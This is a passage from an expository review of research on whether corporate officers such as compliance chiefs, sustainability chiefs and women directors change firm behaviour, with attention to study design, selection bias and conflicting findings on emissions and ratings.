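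It is harder to tell whether the 15% is causal. Germann and colleagues concede that fixed effects may not be easy to defend over as many as 12 years, since a company's culture and other unmeasured traits can change in that time. Their main instrument was the share of a company's peers with a marketing chief. They argue that peers cannot easily observe a company's culture or act on it together, so their appointments should be unrelated to the company's unmeasured traits. But an industry boom could both raise a company's value and give its peers the money to hire marketing chiefs.

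Grewal told UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where he teaches, that "yes, there is a causal link". The American Marketing Association (2020) gave the paper a prize for its long-term contribution, and the prize committee credited it with resolving contradictory findings, which seems too strong. It is reassuring that most of the methods agree, because they rest on different assumptions, but some could share a flaw. For example, if a company hires a marketing chief as part of a new growth strategy, that could bias several of them in the same way.

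### Appointments that follow a death

A better design starts with an event that the firm did not choose, such as a director's death. *The Effect of Female Director Representation on Workplace Gender Diversity* (Byker, Malik and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the first woman on an all-male board changes who works at the company. A board may appoint a woman as part of a wider effort to employ more women, so she may not be the cause of a later rise in their numbers. The paper looks separately at companies where the first woman joined after a director had died. These companies did not choose when the seat came open, so her arrival was less likely to coincide with a planned reform.

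Byker and colleagues used US Census records of employees to compare these companies with others whose boards were still all male. Because the Census Bureau limits what researchers may publish from such records, they reported only the direction and statistical significance of each result, not its size. An earlier draft of their paper shows that women's share of employees was higher in every year after the appointment, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first of those years, and only at the lenient 10% level. The result was clearer among employees paid more than their company's average, for whom the difference was significant in the year of the appointment and the next two years. However, that group also showed a weakly significant difference three years before the appointment, which raises a mild concern that the two sets of companies may not have been on parallel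 trends.

Even when a death determines the timing of a vacancy, the board chooses the replacement. Boards that replaced a dead man with a woman may already have been keener to employ women than boards that chose another man. Researchers could instead compare all companies where a director died, regardless of who was appointed next, with companies where none did. But a death can also harm a company directly. Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, examined the sudden deaths of 270 American directors and found that share prices fell by almost 1% on average when an independent director died. Byker and colleagues acknowledge that only random assignment would completely remove the problem.

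The earlier draft also used as an instrument a 2018 California law that required companies based there to have women on their boards. Byker and colleagues again found that women's share of employees rose. This approach doesn't rely on each board's own choice, but the law added less than one percentage point to women's share of board seats, which rose by 5.8 points at California companies and 4.9 points elsewhere. California companies may also have had other reasons to change their hiring after 2018.

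*Board Gender Diversity and Workforce Composition, Compensation, and Retention* (Byker, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the latest version, no longer includes the test based on deaths, but it does give the size of the main result, which shows how much a comparison group can matter. At companies that appointed a first woman director, women's average share of employees rose by 3 percentage points, from 37.1% before the appointment to 40.1% afterwards. The estimated effect was 0.56 points when these companies were compared with others that had not yet appointed a woman but later did. Most of the before-and-after difference therefore had other sources, such as a general rise in women's employment or changes in which companies the averages covered.

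Byker and colleagues also looked for signs that companies had planned other reforms alongside the appointment. Annual reports did not mention women or families more often in the years before it, though companies do not announce every plan there. The effect was somewhat larger, at 0.66 to 0.74 points, when the new director joined one of the board's three main committees. This may show that her influence mattered, as the researchers suggest, or companies that were serious about employing women might have given their first woman director a more powerful position. The researchers accept that it is impossible to rule out such explanations.

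These results come from companies that mostly chose to appoint a woman. Norway required companies to do so, and a 2018 study by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that this had very little effect on women in business beyond those who joined the boards. Byker and colleagues suggest that new directors had less to improve because Norway already had generous family policies. The difference may also be that a director achieves more at a company that wanted her.

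Deaths can also show what a company loses when someone leaves. Schmid and Urban (*Female Directors and Firm Value*, 2023) found that share prices fell about 2% more when a woman director died than when a man did. This measures what investors expected, which may differ from what the company later did. Part of the fall may also reflect how hard she was to replace, since companies took longer to find successors for women and those successors tended to be less experienced.

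Researchers could in principle study specialist officers the same way, by tracking a company's emissions after its sustainability chief dies suddenly and the post is left empty. But so few listed American companies have a sustainability chief that there would be very few sudden deaths to study.

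## Ethics and compliance officers: surveys and case studies

American firms have had a financial reason to appoint ethics and compliance officers since 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, issued a set for sentencing companies and other organizations. The guidelines called for smaller fines for companies that had made a serious attempt to prevent crime by their employees.

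### What the Sentencing Guidelines reward

A judge who follows the guidelines starts with a base fine, which depends largely on how much money the crime gained or cost. The judge then works out a culpability score, starting from 5 points. FindLaw's *Compliance Programs to Detect and Prevent Crime* lists four things that raise the score: involvement in or tolerance of the crime, prior violations, the violation of an earlier order, and obstruction of justice. An effective compliance program lowers the score, and so does reporting the crime, cooperating with investigators or accepting responsibility.

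The program lowers a company's score by 3 points. Suppose the base fine is $10 million. With a score of 5, the judge multiplies the base fine by between 1 and 2, which gives a fine of $10 million to $20 million. If the program lowers that score to 2, the multiplier is between 0.4 and 0.8, which cuts the fine by 60%, to between $4 million and $8 million.

To earn the discount, a company had to put a senior person in charge of compliance. LSU Law Center's *Sentencing Guideline Standards for Compliance* lists further conditions. The company had to explain its standards to employees, for example through training, and run audits designed to detect crimes. It also had to let employees report crimes without fear of retribution and enforce its rules consistently, if necessary by disciplining people who had failed to notice an offense.

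A company can produce paperwork for almost all of this even if nobody takes the program seriously. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi (2017), in *Regulating for ethical culture*, recount that most large companies set up programs after 1991, but that many of these programs met the guidelines' formal requirements without becoming part of daily work. In 2004 the commission therefore required companies to "promote an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct" (text reproduced in Justia's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program*). The revision also called for the person running the program to have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board.

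Treviño and colleagues point out that the new wording left companies and regulators wondering how to create such a culture and how to tell whether a company has one. It is much easier for a judge to check whether a hotline exists than whether employees trust it.

Judges have hardly ever granted the discount. Only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 got a lower score for an effective program, according to the Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review, published in 2022. About nine in ten had no program at all. This could be because programs prevent crime, or because prosecutors, who also consider programs when deciding whether to charge a company, tend to settle with companies that have one. Most convicted organizations are also small firms, which are unlikely to employ a compliance officer. The figures suggest that the guidelines influenced large companies mainly through the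 threat of a fine and through prosecutors' decisions, but they don't show how well programs work.

### What large firms had in place by 1995

*Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran 2013, a reprint of a 1999 article) surveyed big companies three years after the guidelines appeared to measure what they had done. In mid-1994 the researchers telephoned the companies on Fortune's lists of the 500 largest industrial and 500 largest service corporations and asked each for the name of the officer most responsible for ethics. They then mailed questionnaires to 990 firms and received 254 back, a response rate of 26%.

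The questionnaire mostly asked whether firms had specific things, such as a code, an office or a telephone line, which leaves less room for flattering answers than asking how ethical they are. It did not ask about misconduct, and the researchers did not try to assess whether the programs worked. The firms that replied were similar in revenue, assets and profit to a sample of those that did not, but had more employees (25,865 on average, against 17,637). Firms with little to report may also have been less likely to reply, so the figures probably overstate how much the average large firm was doing.

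Nearly every firm had a written policy. Far fewer had put much work behind it:

| What firms had | Share of firms | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A written ethics policy of some kind | 98% | 45% required employees to acknowledge receiving it at least once a year |
| One officer in charge of ethics | 54% | 54% of these officers spent a tenth of their time or less on ethics |
| A telephone line for questions and complaints | 51% | A quarter of the lines got at most one call a month per 10,000 employees |
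| An ethics or compliance office | 30% | 55% of the offices had at most one full-time professional |

Job titles can overstate how much time officers spend on ethics. Of the 137 firms with a single officer in charge of ethics, only 19 had one who spent more than 90% of the working week on it, according to the University of Delaware, where Weaver taught. An ethics line that received one call a month per 10,000 employees would get two or three calls a month in a firm of 25,000 people. So few calls might mean that employees had little to report, or that they didn't know about the line or didn't trust it.

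A 2020 study of hotline records by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The reports may not have caused these outcomes, since a well-run company may both encourage complaints and break the law less, but the result makes it hard to treat few reports as a good sign.

Chief executives did little about ethics that employees could see. A fifth of them never discussed ethics with the officer responsible for it, and 46% did so once or twice a year. Nearly half of the officers worked on the same floor as the chief executive, so distance was not the obstacle. About a third of chief executives attended no meetings devoted mainly to ethics, and 62% never gave employees a live or recorded message on the subject. Weaver and colleagues doubted that employees would take an annual memo very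 seriously, and thought employees would judge the chief executive's commitment by what they heard from immediate supervisors and through office gossip.

The head of the ethics office reported to an executive vice president or someone higher in 72% of cases, including 18% who reported directly to the chief executive. So an office could report to senior management and still have almost no staff.

The researchers cautioned that firms with few formal measures are not necessarily unethical, since they may rely on informal norms. They also warned that even an energetic program could be "swamped" by other influences on employees, such as how the firm pays them. A salesperson who hears about ethics once a year and about sales targets every week will conclude that the firm cares more about sales.

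Formal programs became more common afterwards. Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of ethics research* (2014) summarizes a 2010 survey by James Weber and David Wasieleski in which 95% of firms had an anonymous hotline and 98% offered ethics training. Nearly three-quarters considered ethical criteria in appraisals, promotions or pay. But Weber and Wasieleski surveyed members of the professional association for ethics officers, whose employers by definition had more than a written policy. Some of the apparent rise in hotlines, from about half of firms to 95%, must come from this difference in respondents.

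### Outside pressure and commitment at the top

The same three researchers then asked why some firms had done so much more than others to support their policies. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999) distinguishes integrated practices from those that are easy to decouple. Integrated practices affect the everyday decisions of employees and managers. For example, if managers' appraisals take account of how they met their sales targets, a manager who misled customers will have to explain it to the person who decides her raise. An easily decoupled practice, such as a code of conduct or a separate ethics office, can exist without affecting everyday decisions, though it may still have a real effect if managers choose to use it.

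The researchers combined survey answers with archival records to test two predictions derived from decoupling theory. They expected outside pressure to encourage easily decoupled practices, which outsiders can see and which disrupt little. They thought top managers' commitment to ethics could encourage both these practices and ones that are harder to decouple, since an executive who cares about ethics may want a code as well as appraisals that enforce it. The data generally supported both predictions.

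Another analysis they published that year looked at the scope of ethics programs, meaning how many elements they had, and their orientation, meaning whether they concentrated on policing employees or on encouraging shared values. Outside factors had more influence on scope, while management's commitment had more influence on orientation. Together, the analyses suggest that a long list of ethics structures mostly reflects how much pressure a firm is under, and that how the firm uses those structures is a better guide to what its executives intend.

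The evidence on commitment is limited because each firm answered the survey only once, so the data cannot show whether commitment came before the practices. Executives might back ethics and then build it into appraisals, but they might also start talking about ethics because an officer hired under legal pressure kept raising it with them.

The person who described the executives' commitment was usually also responsible for the program, and an officer who is proud of the program may describe both generously. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms have committed executives, and that commitment has no effect, so half of the firms in each group have integrated practices. If 20 officers, spread evenly over all the firms, claim both commitment and integrated practices regardless of the truth, the survey would show integrated practices at 40 of the 60 firms that reported commitment (67%) and at 20 of the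 40 that did not (50%). This gap of 17 percentage points would come entirely from how those 20 officers answered.

Any data on outside pressure that come from archives are less prone to this problem, because an officer's mood does not change what a newspaper printed. But pressure is not random either, because regulators and journalists focus most on firms that have misbehaved. Those firms may have had weak integrated practices before anyone pressured them.

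Who applies the pressure may also matter. According to Newswise, a press-release service, John Stevens, Kevin Steensma, David Harrison and Philip Cochran interviewed more than 300 senior financial executives for *Symbolic or Substantive Document?* All worked at companies with ethics codes, and the researchers asked what led them to use the code in making decisions rather than just have one. The energy trader Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, had a detailed code of over 60 pages that seems to have played little part in its executives' decisions.

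The executives were more likely to use the code if they felt pressure from customers, suppliers and shareholders. Pressure from regulators and courts had no separate effect. This complicates the idea that outside pressure produces only symbolic compliance, since some outsiders can withdraw money if they are dissatisfied. However, the executives were reporting on their own decisions, and few would admit to ignoring the code.

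### Why firms create the post and why they fund it

Following firms over time avoids part of the problem with a single survey. In *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (2014), David Chandler examined when American firms appointed an ethics and compliance officer between 1990 and 2008, and how much they then invested in the position. He distinguished between broad critical events that affect many firms, such as a wave of scandals or a new law, and narrow ones that affect a single firm.

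Broad events explained which firms created the post, but how much a firm committed to it depended on that firm's own circumstances. This fits the 1990s finding that general pressure produces structure, and Chandler's data are better because they show the order in which things happened.

Firms appoint officers for different reasons, which complicates research on whether officers work. If a scandal at Enron leads 50 other firms to appoint an officer, many of them will have no problem to solve and may give the officer few resources. A firm that has just paid a large fine is more likely to give its officer a substantial budget, but regression to the mean or the scrutiny that follows a fine could make that officer look effective. Researchers who compare firms with and without an officer will mix these two groups.

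### How employees judge a program

Employees can judge whether a program affects daily work better than a survey respondent at headquarters can. *Managing ethics and legal compliance* (Treviño and colleagues, 1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies about what helped and what hurt ethics and compliance. Employees reported less unethical and illegal behavior where leaders seemed committed to ethics, where the company treated people fairly and rewarded ethical conduct, and where its actions matched its policies. Under these conditions, they were also more willing to seek advice and to give managers bad news.

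A belief that the program existed only to protect top management from blame was among the most harmful factors, as was a culture that demanded unquestioning obedience. The reward structure of the Sentencing Guidelines makes the suspicion about blame reasonable. An employee who signs a form promising to obey the code may suspect that the company wants the signature in case it has to explain itself to a prosecutor.

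*Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, a survey of employees at one large financial services company, also distinguishes between policing compliance and appealing to values. Employees' impression that the program affirmed ethical values was associated with seven favorable outcomes in their attitudes and behavior, while an impression that it was about compliance was associated with four.

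All the employees in that survey worked under the same ethics program, so differences between companies can't explain the results. Differences between employees must come from how they saw the program or how their own managers ran it. But employees who like their boss may also think well of the program and behave better, in which case redesigning it would achieve little.

Experiments can test cause and effect more directly than surveys and case studies, though on narrower questions. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Bruce Davidson and Douglas Stevens had 124 students play managers and investors in a computerized investment game. A code of ethics on its own did not reduce the managers' opportunism or increase the investors' confidence. It did both when the managers publicly signed a statement that they would follow it. A student who signs a pledge in a short game has much less at stake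 than an executive with a quarterly target, but the result suggests why so many firms might have a code and see no benefit from it.

Treviño and colleagues cite research showing that executives view their company's ethical culture more favorably than ordinary employees do, in part because subordinates keep bad news from them. Higher-ranking employees may also be less likely to report wrongdoing, perhaps because they identify with the organization. This is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask one senior officer to describe a firm with tens of thousands of employees.

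Treviño and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys of staff at all levels and advise against having a compliance officer simply check that each element of the program exists. They also see a problem with letting regulators read the answers, because people have a motive to alter or withhold a bad result if it could bring in the bank examiner. They propose that an independent body run the surveys and pass on the results, which would depend on companies being willing to pay for findings that may reflect badly on them.

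### How misconduct spread behind a compliance program

University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017) names Volkswagen and Wells Fargo as companies where having a compliance officer did not prevent a major scandal. Engineers at Volkswagen installed software to deceive emissions regulators, and employees at Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not requested. The two cases show that an officer does not guarantee good conduct, which no one disputes. Evidence that a compliance program had contributed to the misconduct would do more to weaken the case for such officers.

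Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam argued in *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010) that a financial services firm whose salespeople misled customers had kept its formal compliance program separate from the daily business of selling. Regulators and customers took the program as a sign that the firm had its sales force under control. Employees could see that the program had no bearing on how they sold, so they stopped regarding it as legitimate and had no reason to obey it.

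MacLean and Behnam called the result a legitimacy façade. Outsiders trusted the firm, so they did not look closely at its sales practices. Inside the firm, nobody the salespeople respected was telling them to stop, and deceptive selling became normal. When the deception was exposed, the firm lost its standing with outsiders too.

The salespeople in MacLean and Behnam's account had concluded that management did not care, and inspectors had gone elsewhere because of the program. This differs from moral licensing because the salespeople did not feel virtuous.

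The case shows how a program might make matters worse, but not how often that happens. The researchers chose a firm where misconduct had become a scandal, and a firm with an equally empty program but honest salespeople would never have attracted their attention. We also don't know what the sales force would have done without a program. Regulators might have inspected the firm sooner, or they might have been just as slow, since many firms without compliance programs have misled customers for years.

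Some evidence from a larger group suggests that employees do react badly to an empty program. *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk* (2015) surveyed 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where firms had adopted an ethics program without carrying it out, employees thought less of the program, were more cynical and were more likely to feel that their employer had failed to meet its obligations to them. The survey also linked such programs to unethical behavior. Cynicism could cause some of this pattern as well as result from it, because cynical employees are more likely to describe any program as a sham.

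### The Australian survey

Even if an empty compliance program does harm, a fuller one might help. Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen tested this in the mid-2000s by surveying 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer protection law. This area of law suits the question well because its enforcer, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, had for years encouraged businesses to set up compliance systems with elements such as manuals, training, complaints procedures and a person responsible for compliance.

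Many businesses had installed only some of these elements. Parker and Nielsen judged implementation to be generally partial and often half-hearted, though businesses that had experienced enforcement by the commission tended to have done more. Outside pressure looks more effective here than in the American surveys, perhaps because a regulator that has investigated a firm once can come back and check.

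*Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?* (2009) then found that the elements of a compliance system were associated with better management of compliance in practice, such as finding problems and dealing with them. Managers' values, their oversight and the business's resources also made a difference. A firm that bought a complete compliance system but had none of these could expect less from it than the average result suggests.

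Parker and Nielsen's sample was about four times as large as that of Weaver and colleagues, and they asked how firms handled compliance as well as which structures they had. Of the four levels of change described earlier, their results concern internal process and, less directly, conduct. Like the American survey, theirs relied on what each business said about itself at one point in time. Matching the answers to the commission's enforcement records would have been a stronger test, although those records also depend on which firms the commission chooses to investigate.

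### Should compliance answer to the general counsel?

Because so much seems to depend on the support an officer gets, it should matter whom the officer reports to. For compliance officers, the debate has mostly been about reporting to the general counsel. In the survey by Weaver and colleagues, a third of the officers responsible for ethics had titles in the legal department, about as many as worked in ethics or compliance offices. Legal departments also took the lead in investigating alleged violations. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative's *Leading Corporate Integrity* (2010) found that companies disagreed widely about where to place the chief ethics and compliance officer, and reported that many such officers lacked the authority or resources to do the job. It also warned that an officer who serves as window dressing "likely does more harm than good", but this is the opinion of an association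 that serves compliance officers.

American health regulators have pressed hardest to separate the compliance and legal roles. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley attacked the hospital company Tenet over the conflict of interest in having its general counsel also serve as chief compliance officer. When the drug company Pfizer settled charges of illegal marketing in 2009, its agreement with the government barred the compliance chief from being, or reporting to, the general counsel. The health department's inspector general has since advised all health care companies to keep compliance officers out of the legal department.

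The argument for separating compliance from the general counsel's office is that the two jobs can conflict. A general counsel defends the company, and a good defense often involves saying as little as possible. A compliance officer is supposed to find violations, fix them and sometimes report them to the government. Suppose a sales practice is dubious but a lawyer could plausibly defend it in court. The board may hear only that the practice is defensible if compliance reports to the general counsel. A compliance officer with her own access to the board may also tell directors that customers are complaining and that she would end the practice. The general counsel may even have approved the practice, in which case a compliance officer who reports to the general counsel would have to tell the board that her own boss was wrong.

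Opponents reply that somebody has to decide what the law requires before anybody can comply with it, and that this is a lawyer's job. They think the general counsel should interpret the law in the company's interests, and compliance officers should carry out that interpretation. With two independent departments, employees may get conflicting answers about what is legal and pick the one they prefer. Employees may also speak more freely to a lawyer, because American law can keep such conversations confidential. Some opponents add that the government should confine itself to making and enforcing laws rather than designing companies' internal departments.

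Much of the disagreement is about the compliance officer's main task. If it is to interpret complicated rules, as in tax or securities law, it makes sense to put compliance under the general counsel. If the rules are clear but managers may ignore them, as with bribery or false sales records, the firm needs legal interpretation less than it needs someone who can take unwelcome facts to the board. The argument about confidentiality is also weaker than it sounds, because a separate compliance officer can still ask the general counsel to direct a sensitive investigation.

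Under a compromise the Sentencing Commission has had in place since 2010, a company can sometimes keep its sentencing discount even when a senior executive took part in the crime. The head of compliance must report directly to the board, and the company must meet other conditions, including that its compliance program caught the offense before outsiders did. The head of compliance may still work in the legal department.

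Some companies, such as Pfizer, separated the two roles because the government had caught them breaking the law, so selection would bias a comparison between companies that separate the roles and companies that combine them. A fairer comparison would track later violations at companies that settled similar charges, some under agreements that required separation and some under agreements that did not. Even then, prosecutors may demand separation from the companies they trust least, and compliance officers' fear of personal liability could change what they are willing to put in writing under either arrangement.

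## Sustainability chiefs: comparisons of emissions and ratings

Sustainability chiefs are easier to study than compliance officers. American factories have to tell the government how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and rating agencies regularly score large companies on how they treat the environment, employees and customers. Most research on compliance officers, by contrast, depends on what firms report about their own programs.

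Studies disagree about whether sustainability chiefs are associated with lower emissions or better ratings. In one study, companies with a sustainability chief released more toxic chemicals than other companies, while in another, factories released about 20% less after their parent company appointed one. The evidence is too mixed to support the claim by Weinreb Group, the recruiter, that the profession has "a proven track record of impact".

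### What the Toxics Release Inventory records

The most useful pollution data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that the US Environmental Protection Agency runs under a 1986 right-to-know law. According to *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024), the register covers plants that have more than 10 full-time employees, belong to one of 400 industries and use at least one of nearly 600 listed chemicals. Each plant reports how many pounds of each chemical it released into the air, water and ground. The average company in that study released about 2.58 million pounds a year between 2007 and 2019, more than half of it into the ground.

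The main advantage of these figures over ratings is that a company cannot lower them by giving someone a title. But plants often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new officer who improves the estimates could make releases appear to rise or fall. *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* cites earlier research that found little evidence that plants overstate or understate their releases.

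Researchers also have to avoid mistaking a change in reporting for a change in pollution. If the government adds a chemical to the list that plants must report, a plant's recorded releases can jump even if its pollution hasn't changed. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026), a study of releases from 1992 to 2023, therefore uses the same chemicals and industries throughout. It treats some plants as contributing zero to recorded releases in a given year, but cautions that this does not prove they released nothing. It also counts only on-site releases, so a factory that starts trucking its waste to a disposal company looks cleaner.

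Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so total pounds are only a rough measure of danger. The inventory also leaves out carbon dioxide, so it cannot show whether a sustainability chief has done anything about climate change.

### More pollution at companies with a chief

Patricia Kanashiro and Jorge Rivera used the inventory to study 123 companies in the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2011. They found that companies with a sustainability chief released more pollution than companies without one, and they got similar results when they looked at changes in releases instead of levels. They had expected the opposite, because a company in a dirty industry is under pressure to hire someone who can lead a cleanup.

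To deal with selection, they used propensity score matching, which compares companies whose recorded traits make them about equally likely to have a chief. Like any matching, it misses unrecorded differences. Suppose two refiners of the same size release the same amount of pollution, and one is secretly planning to expand. Its managers know the neighbors will object, so they appoint a sustainability chief before construction starts. The expansion then increases releases, and the chief appears to have made pollution worse even if she persuaded the company to install better filters.

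Chief executives also watch their rivals when they decide whether to create the post. In *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that both responsible and irresponsible conduct by other companies in an industry can draw a chief executive's attention to the competition for public approval. A scandal at one chemical company could therefore lead several others to appoint sustainability chiefs, and could also bring in inspectors who make all of them record their releases more carefully.

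Kanashiro and Rivera's result is therefore weak evidence that sustainability chiefs increase pollution, but it makes it harder to believe that appointing one usually brings a large and quick reduction. If it did, companies with chiefs must have been heading for much higher releases than similar companies without them.

### When regulators are strict

Kanashiro and Rivera also found that having a sustainability chief was associated with better environmental performance at companies that faced strict environmental regulation. This is separate from the finding that strict rules reduce pollution. In a hypothetical example, companies with a chief release 110 units of pollution under lax rules and 76 under strict rules, while companies without one release 100 and 80. Strict rules lower releases in both groups, but companies with a chief release 10 more units than those without one under lax rules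 and 4 fewer under strict rules.

They suggest that enforcement makes companies monitor their releases and makes someone responsible for them. A sustainability chief can then tell a plant manager that a leaking valve will lead to a fine, instead of asking him to fix it for the sake of the river. This would help make up for her lack of authority over the plant.

Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that a post is more likely to be an empty gesture where outsiders cannot see the results. Every company in the sample had to report its toxic releases, whether or not its regulators were strict, so outsiders could see the results in all cases. Even so, the post seemed to help only where somebody enforced the rules. Similarly, in the Australian survey of compliance systems, businesses that had experienced enforcement tended to have done more to put their systems into practice.

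However, companies have some control over how strictly regulators treat them. A company that cares little about pollution may put its dirtiest plants where the rules are lax and hire a sustainability chief to deal with the criticism. That would produce the same pattern even if chiefs had no influence on plants.

### Factories before and after an appointment

A later study used the inventory's records to follow individual American manufacturing plants, rather than whole companies, from 2000 to 2020. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a plant's toxic releases after its parent company appointed a sustainability chief with the change at other plants. They estimate that an appointment reduces a plant's releases by about 20%. For a company that released the 2.58 million pounds mentioned earlier, a 20% cut would be about 520,000 pounds a year.

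The reduction was especially large at plants in underserved communities. Companies have built heavily polluting plants more often in communities of color than in mostly white areas, so the researchers see the sustainability chief post as a possible remedy for a harm that regulators have struggled to address. Plants in these communities may have started with more pollution to cut.

The researchers suggest that source reduction may explain the fall. Source reduction means using or producing less of a toxic chemical, for example by switching to a safer solvent, rather than treating the waste afterwards. Plants must list these measures for each chemical they report to the inventory, so researchers can check whether appointing a chief is linked to changes at the plants. If a plant switches solvents after the appointment and its releases of the old solvent fall, the appointment is harder to dismiss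 as merely symbolic.

This is the most promising evidence that sustainability chiefs reduce pollution, and 20 years of data is long enough for slow changes to appear. But the 20% estimate is reliable only if the parallel-trends assumption holds, and a company may have appointed the chief and ordered the new solvent as part of the same plan.

Plant closures could also distort the figure. If a company closes an old factory soon after appointing a chief, and the data count the closed factory as releasing nothing, the closure looks the same as eliminating all of the factory's emissions through cleanup. The air nearby does get cleaner, but production may have moved to a plant in another country.

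In a study that gives every plant equal weight, a large average percentage cut can also accompany a small fall in total pollution. Suppose a company has nine plants that each release 10 tonnes and one that releases 910 tonnes. If the nine small plants each cut their releases by 20% and the large one makes no cut, the average cut is 18%, but the company's total falls by less than 2%.

### Ratings before and after an appointment

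Ratings cover much more than pollution, but they depend on the rater's judgment. KLD Research & Analytics, an American rating agency, recorded "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. A recycling program might count as a strength and a fine for mishandling hazardous waste as a concern.

*The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance* (Peters, Romi and Sanchez, 2018) used only the concerns, because earlier research had found that environmental concerns reflect a company's actual performance better than strengths do. It added up each company's concerns in six areas: the environment, community, employee relations, human rights, diversity and products. The companies in the sample averaged 2.4 concerns.

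The sample covered 419 companies in the S&P 500 from 2002 to 2008, with 79 appointments. Peters and colleagues accepted a wide range of titles, such as sustainability vice president and environmental director, so they found far more officers than the 29 Weinreb Group counted in 2011 by exact title. They measured how a company's concerns changed over the one, two, three and four years after an appointment, compared with companies that made none that year.

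In the table below, a positive number means that the appointing companies did better than the comparison companies, measured in numbers of concerns.

| Years after the appointment | All companies | Companies with fewer than two concerns before | Companies with two or more concerns before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Two | −0.12 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| Three | −0.11 | +0.68 | −0.46 |
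| Four | −0.02 | +0.92 | −0.51 |

Only the +0.68 and +0.92 are statistically significant. On average, appointing a sustainability chief made no detectable difference. Companies that already had a good record did better after three years, while companies with a poor record showed no improvement. Peters and colleagues conclude that the post may be more symbolic than substantive.

They tried to correct for selection by first estimating what led companies to appoint a chief. Older companies and those with foreign operations were more likely to appoint one, but companies with many concerns were not clearly more likely to. This step works best with an instrument, and they concede that they had no clear one.

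### Does expertise help?

Peters and colleagues expected chiefs with a background in sustainability to achieve more, partly because coworkers and investors would take them more seriously. They also thought appointing an expert could be a sign that a company wanted real change. Of the 79 appointees, 40 counted as experts under a generous definition that included anyone with relevant education, work experience or a position such as director of a social charity.

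Across all companies, hiring an expert made no significant difference in any year. Companies that hired a non-expert did worse, by 0.36 concerns after one year and 0.39 after two. The harm was concentrated at companies with a poor record, where the gap grew to 0.85 concerns by the third year. Peters and colleagues interpret this as the result of hiring someone for show.

That explanation does not easily fit the results for companies that had a good record. Their concerns improved by 0.75 four years after they hired an expert, but by 1.64 after they hired a non-expert. Peters and colleagues suggest that a strong company culture can shape an inexperienced officer, an effect they call "culture capture". This could explain why non-experts did no harm at these companies, but not why they apparently did better than experts. Supporting a theory in which non-experts fail at one company and succeed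 at another requires independent evidence about the companies' cultures.

Some of the gain among companies with good records must come from preventing new concerns, which is useful but different from resolving old ones. These companies each had at most one concern in the year before the appointment, so they could have shed at most one. At least 0.64 of the 1.64 must therefore come from comparison companies picking up new concerns that the appointing companies avoided.

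The results for later years also rest on few appointments. Companies made 48 of the 79 appointments in 2007 or 2008, and the sample shrinks from 1,768 yearly observations for the one-year results to 838 for the four-year results. If the most recent appointments dropped out first, as they would when the data end in a fixed year, at most 31 remained by the fourth year. Splitting these by the company's record and the officer's expertise leaves only a handful in each group, so chance could greatly affect how much better non-experts seemed to do.

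The clearest result on expertise is that companies with a poor record had worse ratings when their sustainability chief was not an expert, but the lack of expertise may not be the cause. A company whose problems are getting worse may quickly promote someone from its communications department because a good outside candidate would take too long to find or would turn the job down. In that case, its problems would have grown under an expert too.

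### Good deeds and bad deeds

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They studied 442 companies in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2014 and looked separately at responsible conduct, such as investing to cut carbon emissions, and irresponsible conduct, such as polluting. A company can do both, so a single combined score may hide a change in either.

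They reasoned that a sustainability chief draws other executives' attention to social and environmental matters, and that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. For example, a river spill gets more coverage than generous sick leave. They therefore expected the chief to do more to reduce bad conduct than to increase good conduct.

The results fit this prediction. Guoli Chen, one of the three researchers, reported in INSEAD Knowledge that companies with a sustainability chief scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activities and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible ones. The larger difference in irresponsible activities suggests that the post matters more for avoiding harm than for starting good works. The units come from standardized ratings, so they can't be converted into tonnes of waste or numbers of accidents.

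Fu and colleagues also asked whether the effect was stronger at companies whose board had a sustainability committee. They write in their abstract that a committee strengthens both effects, but Chen writes in his article that it strengthened the reduction in irresponsible activities and weakened the increase in responsible ones. He suggests that directors and the sustainability chief agree on what counts as harm but may have different ideas about doing good and compete for money to pursue them.

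Chen's version is probably the accurate one, because it is more detailed and includes a result that went against the prediction, which researchers have little reason to invent. According to the abstract, the data also only "largely" support the predictions, so at least one must have failed. In both accounts, a committee is associated with a larger fall in irresponsible conduct.

The reduction in irresponsible conduct was also larger among tobacco companies and others in what the researchers call culpable industries, but Chen reports no sign that the increase in responsible conduct was larger too. This fits Kanashiro and Rivera's finding that the post has more effect under pressure, although the pressure in their study came from regulators rather than a bad reputation.

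### Why the results conflict

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanashiro and Rivera | 123 companies, 2006–2011 | Toxic releases with and without a chief | Higher with a chief, but better performance under strict regulation |
| Factory study | US manufacturing plants, 2000–2020 | Toxic releases before and after an appointment | About 20% lower |
| Peters and colleagues | 419 companies, 2002–2008 | Rated concerns before and after an appointment | No change on average, with gains after three years at companies with a good record |
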